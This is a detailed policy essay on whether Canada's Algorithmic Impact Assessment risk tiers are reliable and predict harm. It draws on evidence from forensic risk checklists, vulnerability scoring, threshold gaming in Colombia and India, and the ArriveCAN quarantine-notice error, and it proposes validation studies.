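In 2012 Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues tested agreement on the Static-99, a point-scoring checklist, by comparing pairs of scores that evaluators had given to the same sexual offenders during routine screening. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when all the variation in scores comes from real differences between offenders, was 0.79 for 600 cases in Texas and 0.88 for 135 in New Jersey.

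Those figures are good, and Static-99 is an easy case because it has only ten items, most of them from official records. Even so, the two evaluators gave an offender the same total only about 55% of the time.

Agreement can be much worse when the assessors work for opposing sides. In 2008 Daniel Murrie and colleagues found 23 trials in one US state in which the prosecution's and the defence's experts had scored the same offender on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. Assessors score each of its 20 items 0, 1 or 2 after studying the person's record and usually interviewing them. The intraclass correlation between the two sides' scores was 0.39, while trained raters in research studies usually exceed 0.8. The differences mostly favoured the side that had hired the expert.

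Lawyers could have caused this by choosing experts whose views they already knew. To rule that out, Murrie and colleagues ran an experiment, published in 2013. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same case files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

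The bias was stronger on the psychopathy checklist than on an updated version of Static-99, whose items leave less room for judgment. The AIA has items of both kinds.

AIA teams also have an interest in the result, since they assess their own projects and a lower level means less work. They could lean towards mild answers without meaning to, as the experts seem to have done. No opposing team fills in a second form, so nobody sees how far the scores would differ. If a government tested reliability by having two members of the same project team complete the AIA, it might find excellent agreement between two scores that were both too low. At least one assessor in such a test should come from outside the project.

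### Security analysts and the CVSS

Among scoring systems with a published consistency study, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) may be the most similar to the AIA. Security teams use it to rate software flaws. In version 3.1, an analyst answers eight questions, such as whether an attacker needs a password. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, and cut-offs sort the scores into low, medium, high and critical.

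In a study presented in 2024, Julia Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users online and found that the users answered some of the questions inconsistently, even for very common types of flaw. When the researchers later asked 59 users to rate the same flaws again, 68% gave different severity ratings. Most users knew that the scoring had problems but still found it useful.

In version 3 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws, one answer can change the severity class. Consider a flaw that an attacker can easily exploit over the internet with an ordinary user account, and that gives complete control of the software. The flaw scores 8.8 (high) if the analyst decides that the damage stays within the vulnerable software, and 9.9 (critical) if the analyst decides that it can spread to other components. Version 4.0, released in 2023, dropped this question,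 called "Scope", which many users had found confusing.

Analysts may agree more in daily work than these figures suggest, because they can examine the software and survey respondents can't. But many analysts also score flaws regularly and have a public guide with worked examples, while a federal project team may complete the AIA once or twice and has to answer 65 risk questions about a whole system. The CVSS findings cover only consistency, not whether attackers exploit the flaws with the highest scores.

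### How often measurement error changes the tier

Reliability can be converted into the chance that a system ends up in the wrong tier. The standard error of measurement (SEM) is the typical size of the error in a single score:

SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary across systems. Suppose AIA scores have an SD of 20 points and a reliability of 0.8, about the reliability the Texas evaluators achieved with Static-99. The SEM is then 20 × √0.2, or 8.9 points.

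Suppose a system has a true score of 50, meaning the average it would get from a large number of independent assessors. If the cut-off is 42.5 points, which is close to where Level I ends on the current form, the system is 7.5 points, or 0.84 SEMs, above it. If errors follow a bell curve, an assessor will score the system below the cut-off about one time in five. Two independent assessors would put it on different sides of the cut-off about 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8).

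The chance of landing below the cut-off depends on both the system's true score and the reliability:

| True score | Reliability 0.9 | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 35% | 39% | 42% |
| 50 | 12% | 20% | 28% |
| 55 | 2% | 8% | 16% |
| 60 | Under 1% | 3% | 8% |

Better reliability does little to prevent misclassification when a system is almost at the cut-off (top row). It helps much more when the system is 10 or 15 points away, where misclassification is more serious.

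The AIA's cut-offs are about 42 points apart. With an SEM of 8.9, about two-fifths of the possible scores between the lowest and highest cut-offs are within one SEM of a cut-off, so borderline systems may not be rare.

The real SEM could be smaller, because independent errors partly cancel when a form adds up many answers. If an assessor has a one-in-five chance of giving the less usual answer to each of ten yes-or-no questions worth 3 points each, the standard deviation of the total is 3 × √(10 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 3.8 points. A system with a true score of 50 would then score below 42.5 only about one time in 40.

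Errors in the same direction add up. If one assessor rates each of the seven impact scales a step milder than a colleague does, and each step is worth a point, their totals differ by 7 points. Teams must also choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so a poorly informed assessor will tend to give a lower score than a well-informed one. If every team errs in the same direction, the bias shifts the average, and the SEM doesn't measure it.

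A department could reduce random errors by having a second person independently score any system near a cut-off. Averaging the two scores divides the SEM by √2, to 6.3 points, and lowers the chance of misplacing the system with a true score of 50 from 20% to 12%. Using the higher of the two assessors' tiers instead would lower that chance to 4%, but it would raise the chance of placing a system with a true score of 35 too high from 20% to 36%. That rule makes sense if missing a needed peer review is worse than doing an unnecessary one.

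## Can assessors steer a system below a cut-off?

Canadian officials could fairly easily steer an AI system below a cut-off, but nobody appears to have documented a case of this. Researchers use the term "threshold gaming" for choosing answers or design details so that the total score lands on the preferred side of a cut-off. The best evidence that people do this comes from other fields, where a reported number determined who got health insurance or which factories passed a pollution audit.

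### Why a team might want a lower level

An AIA team scores its own project and can look up the points for every answer in the tool's public code. The project's duties increase only when its score crosses a cut-off. Under the current form, a system with 42 points has the duties of Level I, one with 44 has those of Level II, and the duties don't change again until about 85. A team at 45 points might therefore drop to Level I duties by understating the risk in one answer, while a team at 60 would gain nothing by doing so.

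Time is probably the biggest saving for a Level I project, which needs no peer review. The Government of Canada advises departments to allow one to three months for a review, and reviewers must have a security clearance and at least five years of relevant experience or equivalent education.

Officials also have a reason to score honestly, because outsiders can read the published form. A department that rates a system as harmless and then harms thousands of people with it will look worse than one that asked for a review. But a review is certain to cause delay and a scandal is unlikely, so a team with a deadline may still lean towards the lower risk level.

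### Openings in the rules

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells teams that don't know an answer to select the lowest-scoring option. Suppose a department rents software and doesn't know whether it draws on several data sources, connects to other IT systems or takes input from internet-connected devices. In version 0.10.0 of the form, each "yes" was worth 4 points. If all three answers are really "yes", the rule lowers the score by 12 points, or about 10 percentage points, and the team has little reason to ask the vendor. The Secretariat's spring 2025 wording adds an "unsure" option to a few questions, such as whether the training data represent the clients. The Secretariat could assign points to that option to give teams a reason to find out.

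Teams can also retake the form. The Government of Canada invites users of the online version to complete it "as many times as you need" while they design a system. This helps a team see which design choices raise the risk, but the team can also change one answer at a time until the level drops. The drafts stay on the user's own computer, so a reader of the published form can't tell how many attempts came before it.

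The 15% deduction gives assessors the most room to steer a system below a cut-off. A system with 99 of the 169 risk points scores 59%, which is Level III. If it also has 62 of the 77 mitigation points, the deduction lowers its score to 84.15, or 50%, which is Level II. With 61 mitigation points it would stay at Level III, so the 62nd point lowers the score by almost 15 risk points.

The deduction can lower a system's level at each of the three cut-offs. The ranges below leave out totals in the small gaps between the published bands. The duties come from the April 2023 text of the Directive.

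| Raw scores that drop a level | Change of level | Main duties that the team no longer has |
|---|---|---|
| 44 to 49 | II to I | Peer review, notice to clients, individual reasons for refusals |
| 87 to 99 | III to II | A human final decision, staff courses, approval by the deputy head |
| 129 to 149 | IV to III | A second reviewer, approval by the Treasury Board |

Some safeguards earn points that can help a system avoid the requirement for a stronger version of the same safeguard. In version 0.10.0, a team got 2 mitigation points for letting staff override the system. Those points could help move a system from Level III to Level II, where no official has to look at the decision.

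### The deduction in a real assessment

The deduction that cut the PSPC pay assistant's score from 54 to 46 required at least 80% of the 46 available mitigation points, or 36.8. The assistant had 37, the lowest whole number that qualified, in the earlier of two published versions of its assessment, which the department released in April 2024 according to the Open Government Portal.

The deduction didn't change the level. Scores of 54 and 46 are 43% and 37% of the 126 points then available, and both are Level II. To reach Level I with the deduction, the team would have needed a raw score of 37 or less.

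The department gained no advantage from scoring exactly on the threshold, though such a total looks suspicious. Some of the team's answers also suggest that it wasn't gaming the score. At the time, the assistant ran only on synthetic data made by the department to resemble real pay records, so the team could have argued that the system used no personal information. Instead, it answered "yes", which added 4 points, and gave the data a high security classification, which added another 3. The raw score was still 54 when the department moved the tool to real pay data, presumably because the form already counted those risks.

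The case does show how loosely the deduction is tied to particular harms. The team got the full 15% even though it answered that it had no recourse process, planned or existing, for clients who want to challenge a decision. Much of the credit was also for measures the team had only promised. Teams at the design stage answer questions that begin "Will you", while teams at the implementation stage answer the same questions in the present tense. The pay assistant was at the design stage, so it earned points for an audit trail and a change log that might not have existed yet.

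The second assessment, before launch, is supposed to replace the department's promises with a record of what it has done. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GC HR and Pay* (2026) announces an assessment for the Compensation Virtual Assistant, a search tool for pay staff that was about to go into production. If that tool was developed from the prototype, readers can compare the two forms to see which promises the department kept.

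The Employment Insurance model is harder to judge. It would have stayed at Level II if one answer, about public scrutiny, had not changed. Nothing in either form points to deliberate steering, but an honest change of mind and a convenient one produce the same form, so single cases can't settle whether assessors steer systems below a cut-off.

### What happened to Colombia's poverty score

Manipulation that can't be detected from a single score can show up in a large set of scores. In the 1990s Colombia began using a questionnaire called the Census of the Poor to decide who qualified for social programmes. Municipal officials interviewed families about their housing, schooling and income, and a computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with 47 points or fewer could get subsidised health insurance.

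Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that scores began to pile up just below the cut-off after local officials learned the formula. Their 2010 draft uses about 18 million urban records from 1994 to 2003. It reports that the national planning agency explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and pamphlet some time after July 1997. From 1998, the number of people at each score dropped sharply at exactly 47, the cut-off, and the drop grew over the following years.

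Camacho and Conover checked several innocent explanations for the drop. They applied the same formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody could gain from a low score, and found no drop at 47. The recession of 1999 therefore can't explain the drop in the original scores. The formula itself can't explain it either, because the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers don't cluster below the cut-off. They also found no sign that municipalities had moved on to poorer neighbourhoods.

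Local politicians seem to have done much of the manipulation, since including more voters in a programme could win support for their party. In one municipality, about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods were interviewed on the same day, and all scored 31 and had the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions. Across the country, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers, and 97% of them scored below the cut-off, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey. The drop at 47 was larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, but only for interviews in the six months before the next one. The study does not rule out that families also lied or hid their belongings.

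In the draft's rough estimate, about three million people had their scores changed, in a country of about 40 million. Those three million are equal to about a third of the number who should have qualified.

Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers and most of them matched, so most of the cheating was in the answers rather than in the arithmetic. Anyone can recalculate the score on a published AIA in the same way, but that check would miss a team that chose its answers to get the total it wanted.

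In both Colombia's and Canada's systems, the people who recorded the answers had a stake in the total and knew how to change it. Their incentives differed, however. A Colombian politician could win votes by lowering scores, whereas a Canadian project team would save some work and time. The AIA's weights have also been public since the start, so nobody can compare scores from before and after their release.

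### Auditors whom the factories chose

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire and pay private, formally independent auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual arrangement, the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard, although the true emissions were typically higher.

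For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and far fewer plants passed when they should have failed. The more truthful reports also led plants in this group to reduce their pollution over the two years of the experiment.

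This study is stronger evidence than the Colombian one of what causes gaming, because the researchers themselves changed the incentives. It also concerns a physical quantity, which a second technician can measure again, unlike a judgement that a system's effect on dignity is "moderate".

### How a density test works

Researchers look for gaming by counting cases on each side of a cut-off. If people can't control their exact totals, about as many should land just below the cut-off as just above it, because a point or two either way is mostly luck. A sudden drop suggests that somebody moved cases across. The economist Justin McCrary published a widely used version of the test in 2008. It estimates the density of scores (how tightly cases are packed) on each side and compares the two:

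jump = ln(density just above the cut-off) − ln(density just below it)

If scores are distributed smoothly, the jump is near 0. If 40 systems scored just below a cut-off and 20 just above, the jump would be ln(20/40), or −0.69. To compare municipalities, Camacho and Conover used a simpler measure. They took the share of interviews in the few points below 47, subtracted the share in the same number of points above it, and divided the result by that number of points.

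Canada has too few assessments for either method to detect gaming. Kaye counted 22 AIAs in 2024. If their scores were spread evenly between 0 and 100 points, only about two would fall within five points of a given cut-off, and both would fall below it by chance one time in four. If gaming put 70% of such borderline systems below the cut-off, a researcher would need about 37 of them to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. That would take about 370 assessments, roughly 17 times Kaye's count. The absence of documented gaming is therefore weak evidence that gaming is rare.

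The mitigation score may be a better place to look for steering. A mitigation total can affect the level only if it reaches the 80% bar, so a cluster of totals at the lowest passing number would show that teams were aiming for it. The pay assistant's total of 37 is the lowest passing number, but a cluster would need many more such totals.

### Redesign that lowers the risk

Scores can cluster below a cut-off even when assessors answer honestly. A team that learns its design is at Level III might add an appeal process or stop collecting medical records, and then score at Level II because the system is safer. The design-stage assessment is meant to encourage changes like these, but they would also show up as bunching in a density test.

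A team can also lower the score while answering truthfully, by making a real change that does nothing for clients. The points in this table come from version 0.10.0.

| What the team does | Effect on the score | Effect on clients |
|---|---|---|
| Rates a moderate financial loss as "little to no impact" | 1 risk point fewer | None |
| Copies files by hand instead of connecting to another IT system | 4 risk points fewer | None, or more errors |
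| Stops using data sources it doesn't need, so that only one is left | 4 risk points fewer | Fewer privacy breaches and mismatched records |
| Creates a way to challenge decisions | 2 mitigation points more | Wrong decisions are easier to correct |

Only the first row describes a dishonest practice, but the second practice also makes the risk level less accurate. A designer can reduce this problem by giving points to features that cause harm instead of features that accompany it. A question about how often the system mismatches records would be harder to get around with a cosmetic change than one about whether it connects to another system.

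Gaming can do some good when the cut-off is wrong. Camacho and Conover point out that if the Colombians whose scores officials lowered were truly in need, the manipulation may have helped the right people. Likewise, a team may slightly misreport an answer because it knows its harmless tool has scored too many points for ordinary features such as using personal data. But if teams correct their scores privately, the Secretariat never learns which weights are wrong.

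### What the defences would cost

The Directive already provides for publication, which gives outsiders something to check. In Colombia the drop at the cut-off was slightly smaller in places with more community organisations or newspaper readers, though the association was weak and may have other causes. Publication works only if somebody reads the forms. Kaye reports that immigration lawyers study the assessments from Canada's immigration department because the tools affect their clients, but an internal triage tool has no such audience. Publishing the design-stage form next to the final one would show which answers had changed and take very little work, although teams might then explore fewer designs in the official tool.

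Peer reviewers check the answers directly. The Government of Canada tells them to confirm the impact level first and, if they find discrepancies, to stop until the department has dealt with them. This protects the 50% and 75% cut-offs better than the 25% one, because systems below 25% (Level I) get no reviewer.

The department also chooses its reviewers and may pay them, as the factories in Gujarat did. The guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest and recommends experts from outside the department, but it lets the department judge whether a conflict is acceptable. The Secretariat could instead choose the reviewers and pay them from a shared fund. That would add work for a small office and might lengthen a review that already takes months.

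Independent scoring would go further, since an outsider would complete the form instead of checking it. Outsiders have less reason to favour the lower level, but they would depend on the team for most of the facts about the system. It may be best for outsiders to answer the questions that call for judgment, such as those about effects on rights and finances, and for the team to answer the factual ones.

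To prevent manipulation, Colombia's government wrote a new questionnaire and kept the scoring formula secret for the second Census of the Poor, which began in 2003. Camacho and Conover note that other researchers documented manipulation by individuals in that census as well. Secrecy would be even less effective in Canada as long as teams can retake the form, because they could change one answer and work out its weight from the new total. It would also prevent clients and their lawyers from seeing why a system got its level.

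The Secretariat could instead make the cut-offs matter less. It could replace the all-or-nothing deduction with one that grows with the mitigation score:

deduction = 15% × (mitigation score / 77)

For a system with 99 risk points, each mitigation point would then be worth about 0.2 risk points, and the 62nd would be worth no more than the others. Duties are harder to smooth, because an official either makes the final decision or doesn't. Peer review could be assigned by lottery, with the chance of review rising from zero for the lowest scores to certainty well into Level II. Two similar systems would sometimes get different treatment, and project managers would find it harder to plan, but a team could no longer avoid review by lowering its score by two points.

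Random audits would deter gaming if the penalty were large enough. Let G be the time a team saves by wrongly landing in Level I, p the chance of an audit, and P the extra delay for a team that an audit catches. Gaming stops paying when

P > G × (1 − p) / p

If a false answer saves three months and auditors check one form in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 27 months to deter it, which no government would impose on a benefits programme. If they check half the forms, it would have to exceed only three months. The formula assumes that auditors always recognise a wrong answer. They can do so for data sources and IT connections, but not for every rating of impact, because honest assessors may disagree.

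With so few assessments, the Secretariat could compare every Level I form, and every form that got the deduction, with the system's documents before the system goes live. If the number of assessments grew into the hundreds, it could switch to random checks, and by then it would have nearly enough scores for a density test.

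## Do higher tiers go with more harm?

Nobody appears to have compared AI systems' risk tiers with the harm those systems went on to cause and published the results, in Canada or elsewhere. It is therefore unknown whether higher tiers predict more harm, and Canada's published assessments are too few and too alike to settle the question.

### The published assessments

Kaye counted 22 published AIAs in August 2024. The Open Government Portal has since added AIAs for a border agency's reporting app (November 2024), employer inspections in the temporary foreign worker programme (June 2025) and facial recognition for passports (August 2025). Another Government of Canada record, for software that handles customs duties and taxes, dates from December 2025. At least 26 had therefore been published by the end of 2025, and departments may have added more in 2026.

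*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed the federal AI Register, a public inventory that began in November 2025 and lists 409 systems in 42 departments and agencies. The 26 assessments equal about 6% of that number, but this isn't a compliance rate, because the Directive covers only software that makes or supports official decisions and 86% of the registered systems are for internal use. Internal tools, such as a program that sorts visa applications for officers, can still affect the public, so it is unclear how many systems need an AIA.

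Some assessments are also missing from the public record. The legal scholar Teresa Scassa writes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that the assessments should be on the portal "(and some are)". If departments are slower to publish assessments of their most controversial systems, a study of the published ones would make government AI look safer than it is.

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada accounts for many of the forms. In answer to a parliamentary question, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *CIMM* (2023) lists seven assessments published by September 2023, all at Level II. Together with the assessments described earlier and the one for ArriveCAN, Canada's pandemic border app, they give this spread:

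| Assessments | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration department, to September 2023 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Employment Insurance model, 2023 and 2024 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay assistant | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ArriveCAN | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

These 11 are not a random sample, and the other 15 or more may include systems at Levels III and IV. But ten of the 11 are at one level, which makes them a poor basis for comparing levels. The immigration department's seven systems include tools for processing applications from privately sponsored refugees and a tool that sorts visitors' requests for a record of their stay. A mistake would presumably harm a refugee much more than a visitor, yet these tools are at the same level.

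Such a group can provide little evidence about whether higher levels go with more harm, as the AUC illustrates. Suppose one of the ten Level II systems later causes serious harm and the other ten assessed systems do not. The harmful system outranks the one at Level I and ties with the other nine at Level II. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (1 + 9 × 0.5) / 10, or 0.55. This is barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and it is the highest AUC possible for a single harmful system with this spread of levels. The raw scores vary more than the levels, so a researcher would learn more from them, although the levels determine the safeguards.

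### ArriveCAN's level and its failure

ArriveCAN, the app travellers used during the pandemic to submit their contact details and proof of vaccination, has both a published level and a well-documented failure. According to the Government of Canada record, the assessment covered only the software that scanned vaccination certificates and turned the images into text. The Public Health Agency of Canada completed it in October 2021, about a year and a half after the app's launch, and the result was Level II.

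The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (2023) quotes part of the agency's reasoning for the Level II result. The agency considered the impact "reversible and brief in duration" because a border officer would inspect a certificate by hand if the app failed to recognise it.

On 28 June 2022 the Canada Border Services Agency released version 3.0 of the app. The app stored whether each traveller was exempt from quarantine, with "false" as the default. If people with Apple devices selected the travellers for a trip, saved the form and came back to it later, the app never calculated the exemption, so it stayed "false". About 10,200 fully vaccinated, exempt users then received messages telling them to quarantine and report on their health or risk a fine of up to $5,000.

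Border officers could not have caught the error because they worked in a separate program, which made its own calculation and correctly showed these travellers as exempt. The value in the app changed only if an officer edited something in that program, and nothing on the officer's screen needed editing. Officers therefore let the travellers through without telling them to quarantine, but the app later told them to. Public health staff who phoned to check on the travellers also had the wrong value.

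The border agency says it identified the defect on 14 July. It fixed the app by 20 July, and affected travellers got an email on 26 July. Someone who entered Canada on 28 June and obeyed the message would have finished the 14-day quarantine two weeks before the email, so the impact on them was not reversible.

The Privacy Commissioner found that the border agency had broken the accuracy rule in the Privacy Act. The agency disagreed, citing more than 1,800 test cases for the new version and over 2,700 further tests of existing functions. But the Auditor General's *Report 1—ArriveCAN* found that the agency had released 177 versions between April 2020 and October 2022, often with little or no documentation of testing.

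### Could the form have caught it?

The AIA could not have caught the coding error, because its questions concerned a scanner that was working. No questionnaire would find a fault in a "save" function. The government also seems to have skipped the required reassessments. According to testimony on openparliament.ca, the only known assessment of ArriveCAN dates from 2021, despite major updates to the app.

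A better form might have caught a weakness in ArriveCAN's design: the app could order someone to quarantine without an officer's confirmation. The Privacy Commissioner recommends that where officials are supposed to make the final decision, nothing adverse should happen until an identifiable person has taken a recorded action, such as selecting an option or signing a form. A scored question about whether the system required such a step would have drawn attention to the problem. Later versions of the AIA ask whether a system replaces a human decision or only assists with it, but the ArriveCAN team could have answered in good faith that officers decided. Even Level III, which requires a human to make the final decision, might have changed nothing, since the agencies believed they already met that requirement.

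The 2024 version of the form also gave no points for the number of people affected. The border agency told the Commissioner that the error touched 0.5% of submissions in the period, which implies roughly two million submissions in three weeks. That rate would be excellent for many systems, and the Commissioner accepted that routine monitoring would probably have missed the error, but at ArriveCAN's scale it meant thousands of false orders.

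ArriveCAN is good evidence that the form can miss a route to harm, and that a team's confidence in human review can be misplaced. It is very weak evidence about predictive validity. Suppose the levels worked well, and 5% of Level II systems but only 1% of Level I systems failed seriously each year. Among ten Level II systems, the chance of at least one serious failure in a year would be

1 − 0.95^10 = 40%

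One failure at Level II therefore doesn't show whether the checklist works, because such a failure would often occur under a good checklist and would also occur under a useless one. The ArriveCAN failure was also one that outsiders could find, since vaccinated travellers knew that the message was wrong, and one complaint led to an official investigation. By contrast, a claimant whose Employment Insurance payment should have gone up by $300 might never learn of the mistake.

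### Severity scores and real attacks

Software security has the outcome data that AI governance lacks. Analysts disagree about CVSS scores, but researchers can check the scores against records of which flaws attackers use. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which maintains CVSS, also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. Experts designed the CVSS formula, whereas EPSS is a statistical model that researchers fit to observed attacks, using over a thousand facts about each flaw, such as whether working attack code is public.

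FIRST compared CVSS and EPSS on 139,473 published flaws, of which attackers targeted 3,852 in October 2023. The CVSS policy was to fix every flaw that scored 7 or more, the range labeled high or critical. The EPSS policy was to fix every flaw with at least a 10% estimated probability of exploitation.

| | CVSS of 7 or more | EPSS of 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws to fix | 80,024 | 3,735 |
| Of these, attacked within the month | 3,166 (4%) | 2,435 (65%) |
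| Share of all attacked flaws caught | 82% | 63% |

The upper CVSS tiers did go with more attacks. Attackers targeted 4% of the flaws scoring 7 or more and 1.2% of the others. But a security team that followed the CVSS rule would have had to fix 57% of all flaws, and nobody attacked about 24 out of 25 of those that month. With EPSS, the team would have fixed less than a twentieth as many flaws and still covered nearly two-thirds of the attacked ones.

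When a rule has only two tiers, its AUC is the average of two shares:

AUC = (share of attacked flaws in the upper tier + share of other flaws in the lower tier) / 2

For CVSS this is (0.82 + 0.43) / 2, or 0.63, and for EPSS it is (0.63 + 0.99) / 2, or 0.81. The full scores would give somewhat different figures, because a single cut-off discards information. The comparison used version 3 of EPSS, which FIRST replaced with version 4 in March 2025.

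In 2014 Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci compared flaws that attackers had exploited with similar flaws that they had not. They concluded that fixing a flaw merely because it had a high CVSS score was no better than fixing flaws at random. Knowing that attack code was for sale on criminal markets was much more useful.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to CVSS. EPSS was trained on the same kind of attack records that FIRST used to evaluate it, and those records include only attacks that sensors could detect. CVSS was also never meant to forecast attacks. FIRST's guide describes it as a measure of severity, not risk. A rarely attacked flaw can still do enormous damage when someone exploits it, so a team that wanted to minimise expected harm would use both scores.

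In practice, many organisations have used severity scores to set priorities. Under the payment card industry's security standard, for example, a merchant fails an external scan if the scan finds a flaw with a CVSS score of 4 or more. The AIA's levels can be misread in the same way. They describe the stakes of a decision, much as CVSS scores describe the severity of a flaw, but readers can easily take "moderate impact" to mean a moderate chance of something going wrong.

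Part of EPSS's advantage comes from using different facts, so Canada couldn't match it by adjusting the AIA's weights. The most useful facts about a flaw concern what attackers are doing now, which changes after the flaw is discovered. The closest equivalents for a government AI system would be complaints, overturned decisions and recent changes to the software, none of which exist when a team fills in its first AIA.

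### A tier as a rule instead of a forecast

Officials can still reply that a level was never meant to forecast anything. Similarly, a building code can require sprinklers in all towers above a certain height without forecasting which ones will burn.

The American law professor Andrew Selbst offers some support for this view in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). He writes that such assessments are meant to make organisations think about harm early enough to change a design, and to leave a record that regulators and the public can learn from. He expects companies to bend the exercise towards their own interests but thinks the record would still be valuable. The ArriveCAN record was useful in this way, because the Public Health Agency had written down its assumption that officers would catch errors, and the Privacy Commissioner could later compare that assumption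 with what happened.

Selbst's argument supports asking the questions more than scoring the answers. The ArriveCAN form would have been equally useful to the Commissioner without a total score. The points matter only because they determine which systems get more scrutiny, and using them that way needs its own justification.

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) studied impact assessments in other fields and argued that "impacts" are constructs that institutions use as proxies for harms. This supports the officials' reply, because it means that impact is not a natural quantity that the AIA could get right or wrong. But Metcalf and colleagues warned that organisations may settle on measures that suit them and are far removed from what people experience. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in a summary of their work, gives the example of a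 face recognition model whose accuracy must not differ by more than 10% between groups. A company can meet that target while the people the model repeatedly fails to recognise still suffer distress or lose money.

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compared the Level II assessment of the Canadian immigration department's visa triage tool with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The assessment presented the tool's impacts as limited, but applicants described waiting and uncertainty as harms in themselves, which the form does not adequately capture. People who post on Reddit are not a representative sample of applicants, and they can rarely tell whether the tool caused a delay. The department also uses Chinook, an Excel-based program that condenses application files for officers. Chinook is not among the department's seven assessed systems, so any harm it causes would not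 be counted under any level.

The government's own descriptions also weaken the reply that the AIA is only a rule and not a claim about risk. The government calls the AIA a "mandatory risk assessment tool" on its portal, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat says that it helps departments understand and manage risks.

Even if the AIA is treated purely as a rule, it would have to treat similar cases alike, and the Employment Insurance model's drop to Level I suggests that it may not. Its items would also have to cover what matters to the people affected, and its levels would have to agree with an independent judgment of the stakes. Former applicants and claimants could make that judgment, since they know how much a wrong decision hurts.

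The immigration department told Parliament that it had a perfect score on the government's most recent questions about compliance with the Directive. That is creditable, but it doesn't show that higher tiers go with more harm, because a department can fully comply with a rule that sends reviewers to the wrong systems.

The sprinkler rule is also reasonable because sprinklers work, and officials would have to show that peer review does too. ArriveCAN suggests that when a system is reviewed may matter as much as its level. A peer reviewer who examined the scanner in 2021 could not have seen code that the border agency released in June 2022. Checking every major release, whatever the system's level, would have been more likely to find the error.

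## What would it take to validate an AI risk tier?

A government can start checking its AI risk tiers by measuring agreement between assessors, which takes a few dozen systems and about a year of one person's time. Linking tiers to harm takes much longer because it requires years of harm data. The table lists four studies of the AIA, starting with the easiest.

| Study | Main statistic | Proposed pass mark | What it can't show |
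|---|---|---|---|
| Three trained teams score the same 40 systems | Typical error in a score | 5 points out of 169, or less | Whether scores have anything to do with harm |
| Affected people and specialists look for missing questions | Share of serious harms that a scored question covers | All of them | Whether the questions predict harm |
| Teams score 50 systems that failed and 50 similar ones that didn't, without knowing which is which | Share of pairs in which the failed system scores higher | 70% | How often systems at each level fail |
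| Researchers follow a register of systems and count harms | Yearly rate of harm at each level | Rate at Level II at least double that at Level I | What would have happened without the safeguards |

The pass marks are proposals. The Treasury Board should publish the marks it chooses before anyone collects data, because officials who have seen a result can usually find a standard that it meets. Moons and colleagues report that studies of prediction models in medicine routinely overstate how useful the models are.

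### Have several teams score the same systems

Three teams score the same 40 systems without seeing each other's answers. At least one team should come from outside the department. Each team interviews the project staff separately, because working from one prepared file would hide any disagreement about the facts.

The sample should cover the whole scale, with extra systems near the 25% and 50% cut-offs. Most published assessments with known levels are at Level II, and in a sample that lopsided, kappa can shift a lot when one or two systems change level. But a deliberately spread-out sample makes reliability look better than it is in everyday use. The standard error of measurement (SEM) depends less on the mix of systems, so it is the better main statistic.

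An SEM of 5 points is a reasonable limit because a system 10 points from a cut-off would then land on the wrong side only about 2% of the time. About a quarter of the scores between the lowest and highest cut-offs would still be within 5 points of one, but a department could have a second team score those systems. With 40 systems and three teams, the study would measure an SEM of 5 to within about 0.8 points, compared with more than 2 points with ten systems and two teams.

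If each team has two people who need one day per system, the study takes 240 working days. A form that fails should be rewritten before anybody pays for the other studies.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a much smaller pilot, in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately rated ten AI incidents from news reports. Their weighted kappa was 0.56 for the risk level under the EU AI Act and 0.31 for harm severity. These figures are rough, because with ten incidents, one changed answer moves the rate of exact agreement on the risk level by 10 percentage points. The reviewers were also classifying systems that had already gone wrong, whereas an AIA team describes a system before launch.

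### Could a language model do the scoring?

The MIT team also tested eight language models on the ten incidents, because the tracker already uses one to classify reports. They compared the models' answers with the ratings the two reviewers had settled on after discussion. Four of the models agreed with the reviewers on the EU risk level less often than chance would predict.

The team then had one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, read the models' reasoning and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the agreement between the two humans on every classification. The team tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents that had prompted them, which tends to make a method look better than it is. MIT plans a larger study that will hold some incidents back.

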